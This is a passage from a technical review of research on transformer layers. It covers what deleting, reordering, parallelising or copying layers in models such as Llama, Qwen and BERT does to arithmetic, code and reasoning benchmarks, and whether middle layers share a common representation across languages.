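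Retraining can recover more than these figures show. Llama reached about 60 percent on GSM8K after the training on general prompts, which suggests that the retraining method matters a good deal. With about ten times as much data, Qwen kept 54 percent of its GSM8K score instead of 33, but it got worse at MBPP+ and at summaries, and its average over the four written tests barely changed. Shrestha and colleagues say they have not shown recovery to be impossible.

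A much larger effort had mixed results. Nvidia made Minitron by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then training the remaining model on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the intact one. Shrestha and colleagues did some further training and measured 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the reference score. The comparison is rough because Nvidia reported stronger results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, which the public version lacks.

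### Scored options and generated answers

The tests behind the 90 and 63 percent figures differ in both subject and scoring method, so the contrast could come from either. Multiple-choice scoring makes a damaged model look more capable than it is, because guessing earns points. The intact Llama scored about 68 percent on MMLU, so a model that guessed at random among the four options would still keep about 37 percent of that score.

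*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of deleting single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scoring the MMLU test in different ways. When the scoring compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

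They take this as evidence that the deeper layers support multi-step reasoning, which seems too strong a conclusion. Many MMLU questions need only recall, and the questions were the same under both kinds of marking, so the deeper layers may only be needed to produce an answer in a usable form.

Some difference between subjects remains when the marking method is the same. With scored answer options, Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 30 points on the everyday scenes of HellaSwag, but only when Song and colleagues deleted early layers. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, deleting middle layers also lowered the score. The losses on MathQA never exceeded about 6 points, however, far less than the collapses on GSM8K.

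Removing individual weights instead of whole layers can leave a model unable to write an answer it still knows. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the weights from Qwen3 8B but kept all its layers. They looked at short questions about a passage of text that the intact model could answer correctly both in its own words and by choosing from four options. For 12 percent of these questions in English and 39 percent in Swahili, the pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer write the answer.

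In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically fell from first place to third or fourth. The model's most probable answer was right 37.8 percent of the time, down from 46.9 percent. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model's probabilities, at least one was right 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent before. Deleting a layer could well have the same effect, since any edit that slightly shifts the probabilities can push the right token out of first place. In smaller Qwen models, pruning more often also damaged the ability to pick the right option.

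The choice of test can also decide which layers look important. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), a study of how to add knowledge to a model, deleted layers, measured the effect on two multiple-choice tests, and identified the first half of the stack as important. It used those tests because deleting or inserting layers had reduced GSM8K and HumanEval scores to zero.

### Arithmetic, brackets and long answers

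In two solutions to a problem that Nepal and colleagues print, the damaged models chose the right operation but got the arithmetic wrong. The problem is to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it had to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 divided 20 by 8 and got 4 instead of 2.5.

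To test arithmetic without a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether the correct digit was the most probable first token. In Llama, deleting layers near the middle of the stack sharply lowered accuracy, at roughly the depths where GSM8K scores also fell. This test uses only one forward pass, so errors that build up over a long answer can't be the only cause of the damage.

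They then had Qwen answer the same problems both ways. The cut model here lacks seven layers.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct first token | Correct written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After recovery training | 74% | 59% |

Writing the answer out lowers the score by 15 or 16 points in every row. If compounding errors caused most of the harm, the gap should widen in the damaged model, and here it doesn't. But these answers are short. When an answer takes many steps, modest damage to arithmetic can look like a collapse of reasoning. If a word problem takes eight calculations and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each calculation right 99 percent of the time solves 92 percent of such problems, while one that gets each right 90 percent of the time solves only 43 percent.

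Minitron had the same weakness. Pruning lowered the Llama base model's accuracy on the single-digit problems from 58 percent to 13 percent, and neither the 94 billion tokens of training nor the extra round restored it.

Programs failed for a similar reason. Deleting layer 23 from Qwen, the layer that mattered most for mathematics, sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets. One damaged model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one. In a more controlled test, Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen 200 Python expressions missing only the final closing bracket. The intact model supplied the right bracket 85 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model with seven layers removed and 49.5 percent for the retrained model.

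When deleting a single layer from Qwen or Llama caused the sharpest drops in mathematics and programming, the text mostly stayed fluent, so repetition and incoherence do not fully explain those drops. Deleting layer 24 from Mistral made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, but did not lower its scores.

Broken arithmetic also explains only part of the failures. Shrestha and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the errors in 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the version that had lost seven layers and gone through recovery training. Faulty logic accounted for 67 of the intact model's errors and 66 of the pruned model's, while purely arithmetical errors rose from 14 to 23. They interpret this as calculation errors making up a larger share of the failures after pruning.

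That is true of the shares, but the cut model gets nearly seven times as many problems wrong, 70.6 percent against 10.6 percent for the intact model. Scaling each model's sample of errors to its error rate gives a rough estimate of errors per 100 problems.

| Kind of error | Intact | Cut and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic or set-up | 7 | 47 |
| Arithmetic only | 1.5 | 16 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
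| Right answer lost through format or extraction | 2 | 4 |

Counted this way, about two thirds of the additional errors are logic errors. Formatting errors contribute very little by this stage, presumably because recovery training retaught the model the format. The "logic" category is broad, covering both misreading the question and choosing the wrong steps. Removing seven layers may also cause failures that removing layer 23 alone does not. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that layer removal damages only number handling and not reasoning.

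### Models trained to reason at length

Damage from removing layers has more opportunities to show in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two such models, Qwen3 8B and s1.1-7B, in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. Qwen3's MMLU score declined gradually as they removed more layers. But its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that take thousands of tokens each, dropped heavily after they removed one layer and was near zero once they had removed a tenth of the layers.

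These models normally do better when they can write more tokens. Wang and colleagues varied the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that Qwen3 still benefited from a higher limit after losing one layer, but improved little with extra tokens after losing two or three.

Many of the models with layers removed repeated themselves in loops. The share of Qwen3's answers that repeated the same long string of words at least ten times rose from 10 percent to 40 percent when the layer with the lowest Block Influence was removed, and to 100 percent when two layers were removed. Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly eliminated these loops, but accuracy stayed well below the original, so the loops seem to be mostly a symptom of the lost ability.

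When Wang and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, almost every layer mattered for AIME. They conclude that reasoning depends on contributions from layers throughout the stack, which is hard to reconcile with Nepal and colleagues' finding of a few critical layers. The length of the answers may explain the difference. If a solution runs to thousands of tokens, a slight loss of accuracy anywhere could spoil it, so most layers would look critical. The test also has only 30 problems, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by more than 3 points.

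Song and colleagues found a more uneven pattern in Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, where deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy, in some cases by 50 points or more. They also removed the attention heads of layer 35 one at a time and found a few whose removal lowered accuracy by about 60 points, which they call reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last in the model, so these heads may be essential for writing down any answer, whether or not it took reasoning to reach.

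They also suggest that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers, contrary to Nepal and colleagues. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show a smaller effect. The distilled version was slightly more robust when deeper layers were removed, but remained vulnerable to the removal of early and middle ones.

*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (October 2026) reports a result consistent with the AIME findings, although its pruning apparently removed weights within layers instead of whole layers. The pruned reasoning model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. On GSM8K it also wrote twice as much before answering, averaging 799 tokens instead of 386. The longer reasoning may have offset part of the damage on the easy problems, in which case accuracy alone understates the damage.

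### From critical layer to reasoning layer

Deleting a single layer can remove most of a model's mathematical ability. This contradicts the simplest version of the heuristics hypothesis, which predicts only small, scattered losses. Layer 23 of Qwen matters for both word problems and programs, as we would expect if a general reasoning circuit served both. These results alone would favor a general circuit.

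However, closing a bracket takes almost no reasoning. A layer that helps the model track exact symbols would be critical for both mathematics and programming, and would matter much less for trivia and summaries. Either a general procedure or many narrow rules could depend on such a layer.

Nepal and colleagues found that removing only the feed-forward step from Llama's layer 18 did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing only the attention step did very little. In Qwen's layer 23, both steps contributed. Feed-forward steps contain the kind of neurons in which Nikankin and colleagues found arithmetic heuristics, so the Llama result is at least as consistent with a layer that performs pieces of a calculation as with one that coordinates an argument.

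Attention looked more important in a smaller model of a different design. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, a 36-layer hybrid. Each layer runs attention in parallel with a state-space path, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. They switched off either attention or the state-space path in a third of the layers at a time.

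| Switched off | Third of the stack | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 56.8% | 40% |
| Attention | Early | 27.8% | 4% |
| Attention | Middle | 44.1% | 0% |
| Attention | Late | 55.3% | 26% |
| State-space path | Early | 25.5% | 2% |
| State-space path | Middle | 45.4% | 28% |
| State-space path | Late | 53.8% | 16% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that attention in the middle layers is specifically critical for chains of mathematical reasoning. The two middle rows are the best evidence. Switching off either path in those layers lowered MMLU scores by a similar amount, but only switching off attention reduced the GSM8K score to zero.

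The zero by itself is weaker evidence. Each altered model attempted just 50 GSM8K problems, so the difference between 0 and 4 percent is two problems, and switching off either path in the early layers was nearly as destructive. A model also uses attention to look up the numbers in the question and in its own earlier steps, so a model that couldn't do this would fail at word problems however well it reasoned.

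*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, November 2026) tested more directly whether any parts of a model are specific to reasoning. Mishra used four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, two of them distilled reasoning models. He measured an attention head's importance by replacing its output with its average output and recording how much worse the model predicted its own written reasoning. He then subtracted the head's importance on a matched baseline without reasoning to isolate what was specific to reasoning.

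The ranking of heads after the subtraction differed from the ordinary ranking no more than it differed from itself when he recomputed it on another half of the data, so the subtraction left mostly noise. For feed-forward neurons, he tested the two rankings by removing the top 1 percent of each. Removing the neurons ranked highest by reasoning-specific importance raised the prediction loss on reasoning text by 0.42, while removing those ranked highest by ordinary importance raised it by 0.70. As far as anyone could measure in these models, reasoning relied largely on the same parts as everything else.

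Mishra also reports a small experiment from which he declines to draw conclusions. Removing only the highest-ranked head of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 68.8 percent to 1.4 percent. He also removed three randomly chosen early-layer heads, one at a time. Two of these removals made almost no difference, but the third lowered accuracy by 45 points. Three heads are far too few to estimate how common heads like the third are, but the result does show that a huge loss on GSM8K doesn't by itself identify a component that reasons.

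Evidence on reasoning outside mathematics and programming is limited. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on logic puzzles and copied internal vectors from one puzzle to another or from one layer to another. They found that the models process "if … then" rules very differently from rules about all members of a group. This is some evidence against the idea that one procedure underlies all reasoning. However, the models had learned a narrow task with only three possible answers, and the experiment did not delete layers.

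Nepal and Shrestha deleted every layer in turn and could compare each one with all the others, so their result is less likely to come from an unlucky choice than a result from testing a single attention head. Such sweeps still need a comparison with a task that requires a long, exact answer but no reasoning, such as copying a list of numbers. Song and colleagues came fairly close with a task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a value by its key. Only the first few layers mattered on that task, but the researchers scored the answers by likelihood, and that kind of scoring had hidden the role of the deeper layers on MMLU.

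## Reordering the middle layers and running them in parallel

When deleting a layer lowers accuracy, the cause could be the loss of that layer or the changed input to the layers after it. Reordering keeps every layer and changes only the inputs. Language models still perform surprisingly well when their middle layers are reordered, though reordering reduces performance on mathematics much more than on everyday language.

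### Six ways to run the middle of the stack

Sun and colleagues ran the most complete set of these experiments in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They also tested BERT-Large, which has 24 layers and 340 million parameters and processes each token using both earlier and later tokens. They left the outer layers unchanged and altered a block of middle layers, widening it from one layer to nearly all the layers in the model.

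In a six-layer stack where layers 2 to 5 count as the middle, their variants would look like this.

| Variant | What runs |
|---|---|
| Skip | 1 6 |
| Middle repeat (replacement) | 1 3 3 3 3 6 |
| Reverse | 1 5 4 3 2 6 |
| Random order | 1 4 2 5 3 6, for example |
| Parallel | 1, then 2, 3, 4 and 5 side by side on the same input, then 6 with their averaged output |
| Looped parallel | The same, but the averaged output goes through the parallel layers three times before 6 |

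They averaged the random variant over ten shuffles, and kept Llama's weights frozen in all of these comparisons.

For Llama they used GSM8K, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, along with ARC, a set of science exam questions, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. To compare the five, they put each on a common scale:

normalised score = (altered model − guessing) / (intact model − guessing)

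On each of the five benchmarks, an altered model scores 1 if it matches the intact model and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The summary score is the median of the five, so a collapse on one benchmark barely affects it.

Sun and colleagues tested BERT on GLUE, a group of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The standard GLUE procedure trains the model on each task first, so BERT, unlike Llama, could adapt to its new layout. They therefore repeated the experiments with BERT's weights frozen, training only an added output layer.

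### What did the most damage

On Llama 2 7B, looped parallel did the least harm, followed by random order, reverse, parallel and skip. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did by far the most harm, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. BERT also did best with looped parallel and worst with copies.

Models did better with their middle layers reordered than with those layers removed, so a middle layer still contributes something useful when its input comes from a different layer than usual. If it couldn't use that input, it would add noise, and the model would do better without it. Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer failed, which shows that the layers aren't interchangeable. If they all did the same job, the copies would do little harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different operations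 on it.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single layer hurts the model more than skipping them, apparently because the repeated layer pushes the residual stream out of the range that later layers can use. Sun and colleagues compared the internal vectors of Llama 2 7B after skipping its five central layers and after replacing them with copies. Skipping preserved the usual pattern of similarity between layers, but with copies the vectors drifted away from each other and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

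Random order may do better than reverse order because a full reversal swaps the order of every pair of layers, while a random shuffle leaves half the pairs in their original order on average. But *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that reverse order did better than random order in models that make predictions from tables of data instead of text. Their accuracy across 60 datasets was 0.806 with the layers in the learned order, 0.682 in reverse order and 0.650 in random order.

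Sun and colleagues found it curious that running layers in parallel did worse than reversing them. The averaging may be to blame. If M layers all receive the same input x, the average of their outputs is

x + (1/M) × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)]

so each update has only 1/M of its normal strength. With ten layers in parallel, one pass adds about a tenth of the usual total, and it would take about ten passes to make up the difference. This fits their finding that the best number of loops rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole stack ran in parallel. Their own explanation is that some layers contribute only once others have supplied the right input, which looping allows.

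A second set of experiments favours the simpler explanation. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) also ran layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, but added the updates at full strength. They measured perplexity, which was 6.2 for the intact model.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 shuffled | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
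| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

Layers run in parallel at full strength did about as well as shuffled ones. Running layers in parallel pairs worked over a much longer stretch and reduced the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19. Pairing two layers removes only the path that runs through both, whereas deleting a layer also removes its own contribution. Removing layers raised perplexity faster than pairing them did, and merging neighbouring layers by averaging their weights was no better than removing them.

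Calvo González and colleagues describe the effect of shuffling as surprisingly low, and it is low for such a drastic change. But some of what the shuffled layers do depends on their order. Perplexity rises to 9.1, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens instead of six.

Sun and colleagues found that Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

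### Mathematics and the order of layers

GSM8K and ARC scores fell most steeply under most of the variants, including skipping the middle layers, reversing their order and running them in parallel. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on the other benchmarks but much more sharply on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande do, and that some step-by-step reasoning therefore happens within a single forward pass.

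A general reasoning circuit would produce this pattern, unlike the simplest bag of heuristics. But GSM8K is also the only one of the five benchmarks that requires a long written answer, so its score drops easily under any edit to the model. ARC is better evidence because it is multiple choice, like HellaSwag. However, normalising the scores magnifies losses on tests where the intact model is only slightly better than guessing. A loss of 5 percentage points lowers the normalised score by 0.1 if the intact model was 50 points above guessing, and by 0.25 if it was 20 points above. This could explain part of ARC's steeper fall.

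Rearranging layers, like deleting one, can spoil a model's arithmetic but leave its plan for solving the problem intact. Sun and colleagues print one wrong answer, which Llama gave with a few central layers running in parallel. The problem asks for the total cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. Llama set up all three multiplications correctly but got every product wrong, working out 42 × 3 as 142, for example. It then added the products incorrectly and answered 192.50 instead of 243.

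### The painters and their limits

The paper's title compares layers to painters on an assembly line, one of whom specialises in birds and another in wheels. They all understand the same kind of picture, so the canvas can skip a painter or reach them in a different order. A background painted last may cover part of the foreground, but most of the picture survives. Sun and colleagues compare everyday language tasks to a collage, where order matters little, and reasoning tasks to a precise architectural drawing. Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer is like having one painter draw wheels over and over on the same canvas.

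They offer this as a tool for thinking, not a rigorous theory, and it leaves out how closely some layers depend on their neighbours. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of adjacent layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between adjacent updates was about −0.2, so if both updates have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

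So part of what some layers do is correct the previous layer's output. Reordering separates a layer from the one it normally corrects, yet Mistral 7B tolerates reordering about as well as Llama 2 7B, so these corrections can't be essential to everything the model does.

These corrections may matter more for mathematics. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most frequent on numbers, dates, brackets and other punctuation, and least frequent on ordinary words. A line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Exact symbols may depend more on interaction between neighbouring layers, which would help explain why arithmetic suffers when the order changes, but this link is speculative.

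### Do the middle layers share a format?

The reordering results imply that middle layers can use each other's output. Sun and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing residual stream vectors at different depths. In Llama 2 13B, the vectors fell into four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group, and the last one or two. In Llama 2 7B, the boundaries between groups matched the places where skipping or swapping layers became harmful.

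High similarity between layers is weak evidence by itself, because most layers add only a small update to the running total. Averaging over tokens can also mislead. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities close to 1 for almost any two words, even random pairs, because one token near the start of the text had a vector large enough to dominate the average. Sun and colleagues rely more on the match between similarity and behaviour.

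Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found a similar match in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They converted the vector at every depth into next-token probabilities and measured how much these differed between depths, using a symmetric form of KL divergence. Then they skipped or repeated every block of layers and tested the model on exam questions. Layer 6 was a sharp boundary in both experiments, and accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block included layers from both sides of it. Past layer 25, the probabilities became similar again, and skipping layers did little harm. They tested only one model on one benchmark, but their comparison doesn't rely on cosine similarity.

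### One format for different languages and kinds of data

Layers could share a format with each other without different languages sharing it, but many researchers have found signs of both kinds of sharing in the middle layers. In the comparison of four English and Chinese sentences from *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, described earlier, pairs that differed in both language and content had an average similarity of 0.835. Keeping the content the same raised this by 0.085, while keeping the language the same raised it by only 0.047.

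After the author subtracted the average of the four sentences, pairs with the same content became more alike in the middle layers, while the other pairs became less alike. He takes this as evidence that the model actively separates content from language. But the subtraction forces the remaining vectors to add up to zero. If they have equal lengths, their six pairwise similarities must total −2, so when some pairs become more alike, others must become less alike. The experiment shows that content outweighs language in these layers, but not that the model actively separates them.

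*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 5,260 pairs of professionally translated English and Chinese sentences. The models' vectors for translations were clearly more alike than those for unrelated sentences, but only in the middle layers. The paper also applied the model's final conversion into token scores directly to the middle layers' vectors, a method known as the logit lens. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed.

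The researchers found similar effects for code, images and sound. After a comma in a Python list, for example, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured the word "and", although Python requires another item there. To test whether the shared vectors affect the output, the researchers used English words to alter them. Adding the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" made Llama 2 write a two-argument version of a Python function in up to 67 percent of 159 cases. In a model that handles both images and text, replacing the vectors for a patch of colour with ones derived from English colour words changed the colour the model reported more than 80 percent of the time.

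Wu and colleagues' results for code and images are much better evidence that models use the shared format than their attempt to change the sentiment of a text. Using English words to steer Chinese text towards positive sentiment moved the average score only from 0.178 to 0.179, while repeated runs differed by about 0.03. They nevertheless call the cross-lingual steering consistently successful.

Translation also seems to draw on it. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) predicted how well Llama 3.1 8B translates between two languages from its exam scores in each. These scores explained 73.9 percent of the variation between language pairs, and adding an interaction between the two languages raised this only to 74.1 percent. A model with separate machinery for each pair would probably show a larger interaction.

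The middle layers can still retain information about the original language. *LASA* (2026) found that inputs cluster by meaning in intermediate layers and by language in early and late ones. But *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) could identify the language at every depth of Llama 3.2 1B. Martins and Dunn averaged the vectors of 400,000 parallel sentences in each of Portuguese, Spanish and French. At the first, middle and last layers, about 98 or 99 percent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

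The two findings are compatible. Averaging hundreds of thousands of sentences cancels out their content, so a small but consistent trace of the language is enough to identify it. Each sentence's vector can still contain its meaning in a form that other languages share.

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why the middle layers should contain both shared and language-specific information. They trained small transformers on pairs of invented languages that share abstract grammatical rules but have different words and low-level rules. The best possible way to predict the next word in these languages is to infer abstract structure from the words, then work back down from that structure to a word. The middle steps use structure that both languages share, but they also have to carry language-specific details forward for the output.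 The trained models followed this pattern, and their representations of translations were most alike in the middle layers but never identical.

Two models trained separately, one on each language, also represented translations similarly. Doshi and colleagues therefore distinguish similarity, where the same sentences are neighbours in both languages, from alignment, where both languages use the same directions in the vector space. The distinction also applies to layers. A layer's weights respond to particular directions, so it can use another layer's output only if the directions match. If a model still works after its layers are reordered, that is therefore better evidence that the layers share a format than similarity alone.

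In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a shared internal format for reasoning in prose, mathematical notation and Python. They wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and simple deductions, in six forms and compared the internal vectors of five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors depended far more on a problem's form (correlations of 0.43 to 0.53) than on its concept (0.10 to 0.20). The concept's effect was strongest in the middle layers.

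Replacing a vector from a mathematical version with one from the English version left 65 to 73 percent of the ten most probable next tokens unchanged. For Python, only 16 to 22 percent stayed the same. The researchers also found ten directions that seemed to represent the concept regardless of form. Replacing only those directions preserved 90 to 96 percent of the top tokens, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a "Format-Agnostic Reasoning Subspace". Editing ten directions out of thousands may preserve the output only because it changes so little, though they also report that removing those directions disrupts the model.

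Even a format shared by every language and notation would not show that models use one reasoning procedure, because a collection of heuristics could benefit from it as much as a general reasoning circuit. For example, a narrow rule that reads the concept "Paris" from the residual stream would work equally well for English and Chinese.

### Earlier experiments on BERT

Two early studies of the 12-layer BERT-Base reached apparently opposite conclusions about layer order. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the layers of the pretrained model and then trained it on 5,000 examples of each of three language tasks. On average, the shuffled model did little better than one that started with random weights, so shuffling had destroyed most of the benefit of pretraining. Shuffles that worked well or badly for one task tended to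 do the same for the other two, which suggests that the tasks relied on similar connections between layers.

In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then shuffled its layers. The intact model got 80.14 percent right, and swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by only about 2 percent on average. They then kept some layers in place and shuffled the rest in 100 different ways. Median accuracy fell to chance only when three or fewer layers kept their positions.

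After three more passes through about 39,000 training examples, some shuffled models with at least five layers left in place matched or beat the original score. Models with fewer layers left in place also recovered much of their lost accuracy. The researchers repeated the layer experiments on small image classifiers and, like Veit and colleagues, traced the tolerance mainly to the additive connections around each layer.

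The timing of the shuffle probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' model had learned the task before the shuffle, so further training only had to repair the connections between layers. Tamkin and colleagues' model had to repair those connections and learn the task at the same time, from about an eighth as many examples, though both models received just under 2,000 weight updates after the shuffle.

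The results also conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the shuffled models that recovered best, many of which kept several layers in place, while Tamkin and colleagues report the average after shuffling the whole stack. The two groups used different tasks, too. To isolate the effect of when the layers are shuffled, someone would have to apply the same shuffles before and after training on the same task, with the same number of examples.

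## Exchanging two layers compared with overwriting one of them

Calling two layers interchangeable can mean that their order doesn't matter, that either can do the other's job, or that the model can manage without one of them. Two layers can be interchangeable in one sense but not another. The BERT model that Zhao and colleagues tested tolerated exchanges of neighbouring layers, but filling all 12 positions with copies of a single layer reduced its performance to chance. Copying the central layer had much the same effect on Llama 2 7B. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between exchanging and copying.

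### Why an exchange can do less damage

Suppose that each layer computes its update by multiplying its input by a fixed matrix. Layer A then turns x into x + Ax, or (I + A)x, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Running A and then B gives

(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA

and the opposite order gives

(I + A)(I + B) = I + A + B + AB

Both orders keep both updates, so the results differ only by BA − AB. The product BA is layer B's response to what A has added. Deleting A leaves I + B, which loses A as well as BA. Overwriting B with a copy of A gives

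(I + A)(I + A) = I + 2A + A²

which loses B and counts A twice.

If A = [[0, 0.1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]], written row by row, then layer A adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first, and layer B adds a tenth of the first to the second.

| Edit | Combined matrix | Largest change in any entry |
|---|---|---|
| None (A, then B) | [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1.01]] | |
| Interchange (B, then A) | [[1.01, 0.1], [0.1, 1]] | 0.01 |
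| Deletion of A | [[1, 0], [0.1, 1]] | 0.1 |
| Replacement of B with a copy of A | [[1, 0.2], [0, 1]] | 0.1 |

Swapping the layers does a tenth of the damage because it affects only products of the two updates, and 0.1 times 0.1 is 0.01. With entries of 1 instead of 0.1, the advantage disappears because every edit changes at least two entries by 1. The intact pair gives [[1, 1], [1, 2]], swapping gives [[2, 1], [1, 1]], deleting A gives [[1, 0], [1, 1]] and replacement gives [[1, 2], [0, 1]].

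If neither of two neighbouring layers can change its input by more than a tenth of that input's length, swapping them can move the result by at most about two hundredths of that length. A model can therefore tolerate the swap just because its updates are small, whether the layers are successive steps of one procedure or unrelated rules.

Exchanging two layers can be harmless even when their updates are large. If layer A only rescales the first coordinate and layer B only rescales the second, their order makes no difference however large the rescaling, but losing either could ruin the result. A harmless exchange therefore doesn't show that a model can do without either layer.

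Larger rearrangements combine many small differences. Reversing a run of n layers changes the order of n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 55 for 11 layers. The order of a long run can therefore matter a lot even if swapping any two neighbouring layers has little effect.

### Order in trained networks

A similar rule holds approximately for real layers, which are not fixed matrices. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, estimates that the outputs of the two orders differ by roughly the product of the sizes of the two updates. Park was solving a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which challenged people to reassemble a small network of 48 blocks, each adding to its input.

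After matching up the two halves of each block, Park sorted the blocks by the size of their updates, then swapped neighbours whenever this brought the network's outputs closer to the original's. After 122 swaps the order was exactly right. Before the last swap, with one neighbouring pair still the wrong way round, the mean squared error was only about 0.00005. These blocks were therefore nearly interchangeable in order, but their order still had a measurable effect on the output. The network had no attention and processed 48 numbers at a time, so the result may not carry over to language models.

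Zhao and colleagues directly tested the role of addition by training three versions of a small classifier for handwritten digits. Exchanging neighbouring layers reduced the plain version's accuracy to chance, and adding layer normalization didn't help. When each layer added to its input instead of replacing it, the same exchange barely reduced accuracy.

Small updates can't be the whole explanation for transformers, because a layer may react strongly to a small change in its input. For real layers, the difference between the two orders is approximately

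J_B f_A(x) − J_A f_B(x)

where f_A and f_B are the updates and J_A and J_B describe how each update responds to small changes in the layer's input. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, estimated the strongest possible response of each layer. In GPT-2-Medium it averaged between 1.06 and 1.47 in layers 4 to 11, counting from 0, and fell below 1 in most of the later layers. In Pythia-410M it climbed from about 1 at layer 12 to about 12 at the last layer. A value above 1 means that the layer can amplify a change, at least in its most sensitive direction. Garcia suggests that the two terms in the formula partly cancel for some neighbouring layers, which would make their order unimportant even where each term is large.

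Csordás and colleagues measured the dependence between layers more directly, in Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer and recorded how much the later layer's update changed. Only scattered pairs of layers showed strong dependence, and the layers in a pair were not always close together. Exchanging two neighbouring layers leaves most pairs of distant layers in their original order. A model could therefore contain the chain of dependent steps that a general reasoning circuit requires and still work after any exchange of neighbours.

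### Two distances between layers

Garcia built one measure from exchanging two layers and another from overwriting one of them. Both use the KL divergence from the intact model's next-token probabilities to the altered model's, averaged over a set of prompts.

- Interchange distance is the divergence after the two layers exchange positions.
- Replacement distance is the divergence after one layer overwrites the other. Garcia tries both directions and keeps the larger result.

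A distance of 0 means the edit leaves the predictions unchanged. Garcia calls a pair strongly similar if its replacement distance is below 0.05 and conditionally similar if the distance is between 0.05 and 0.10.

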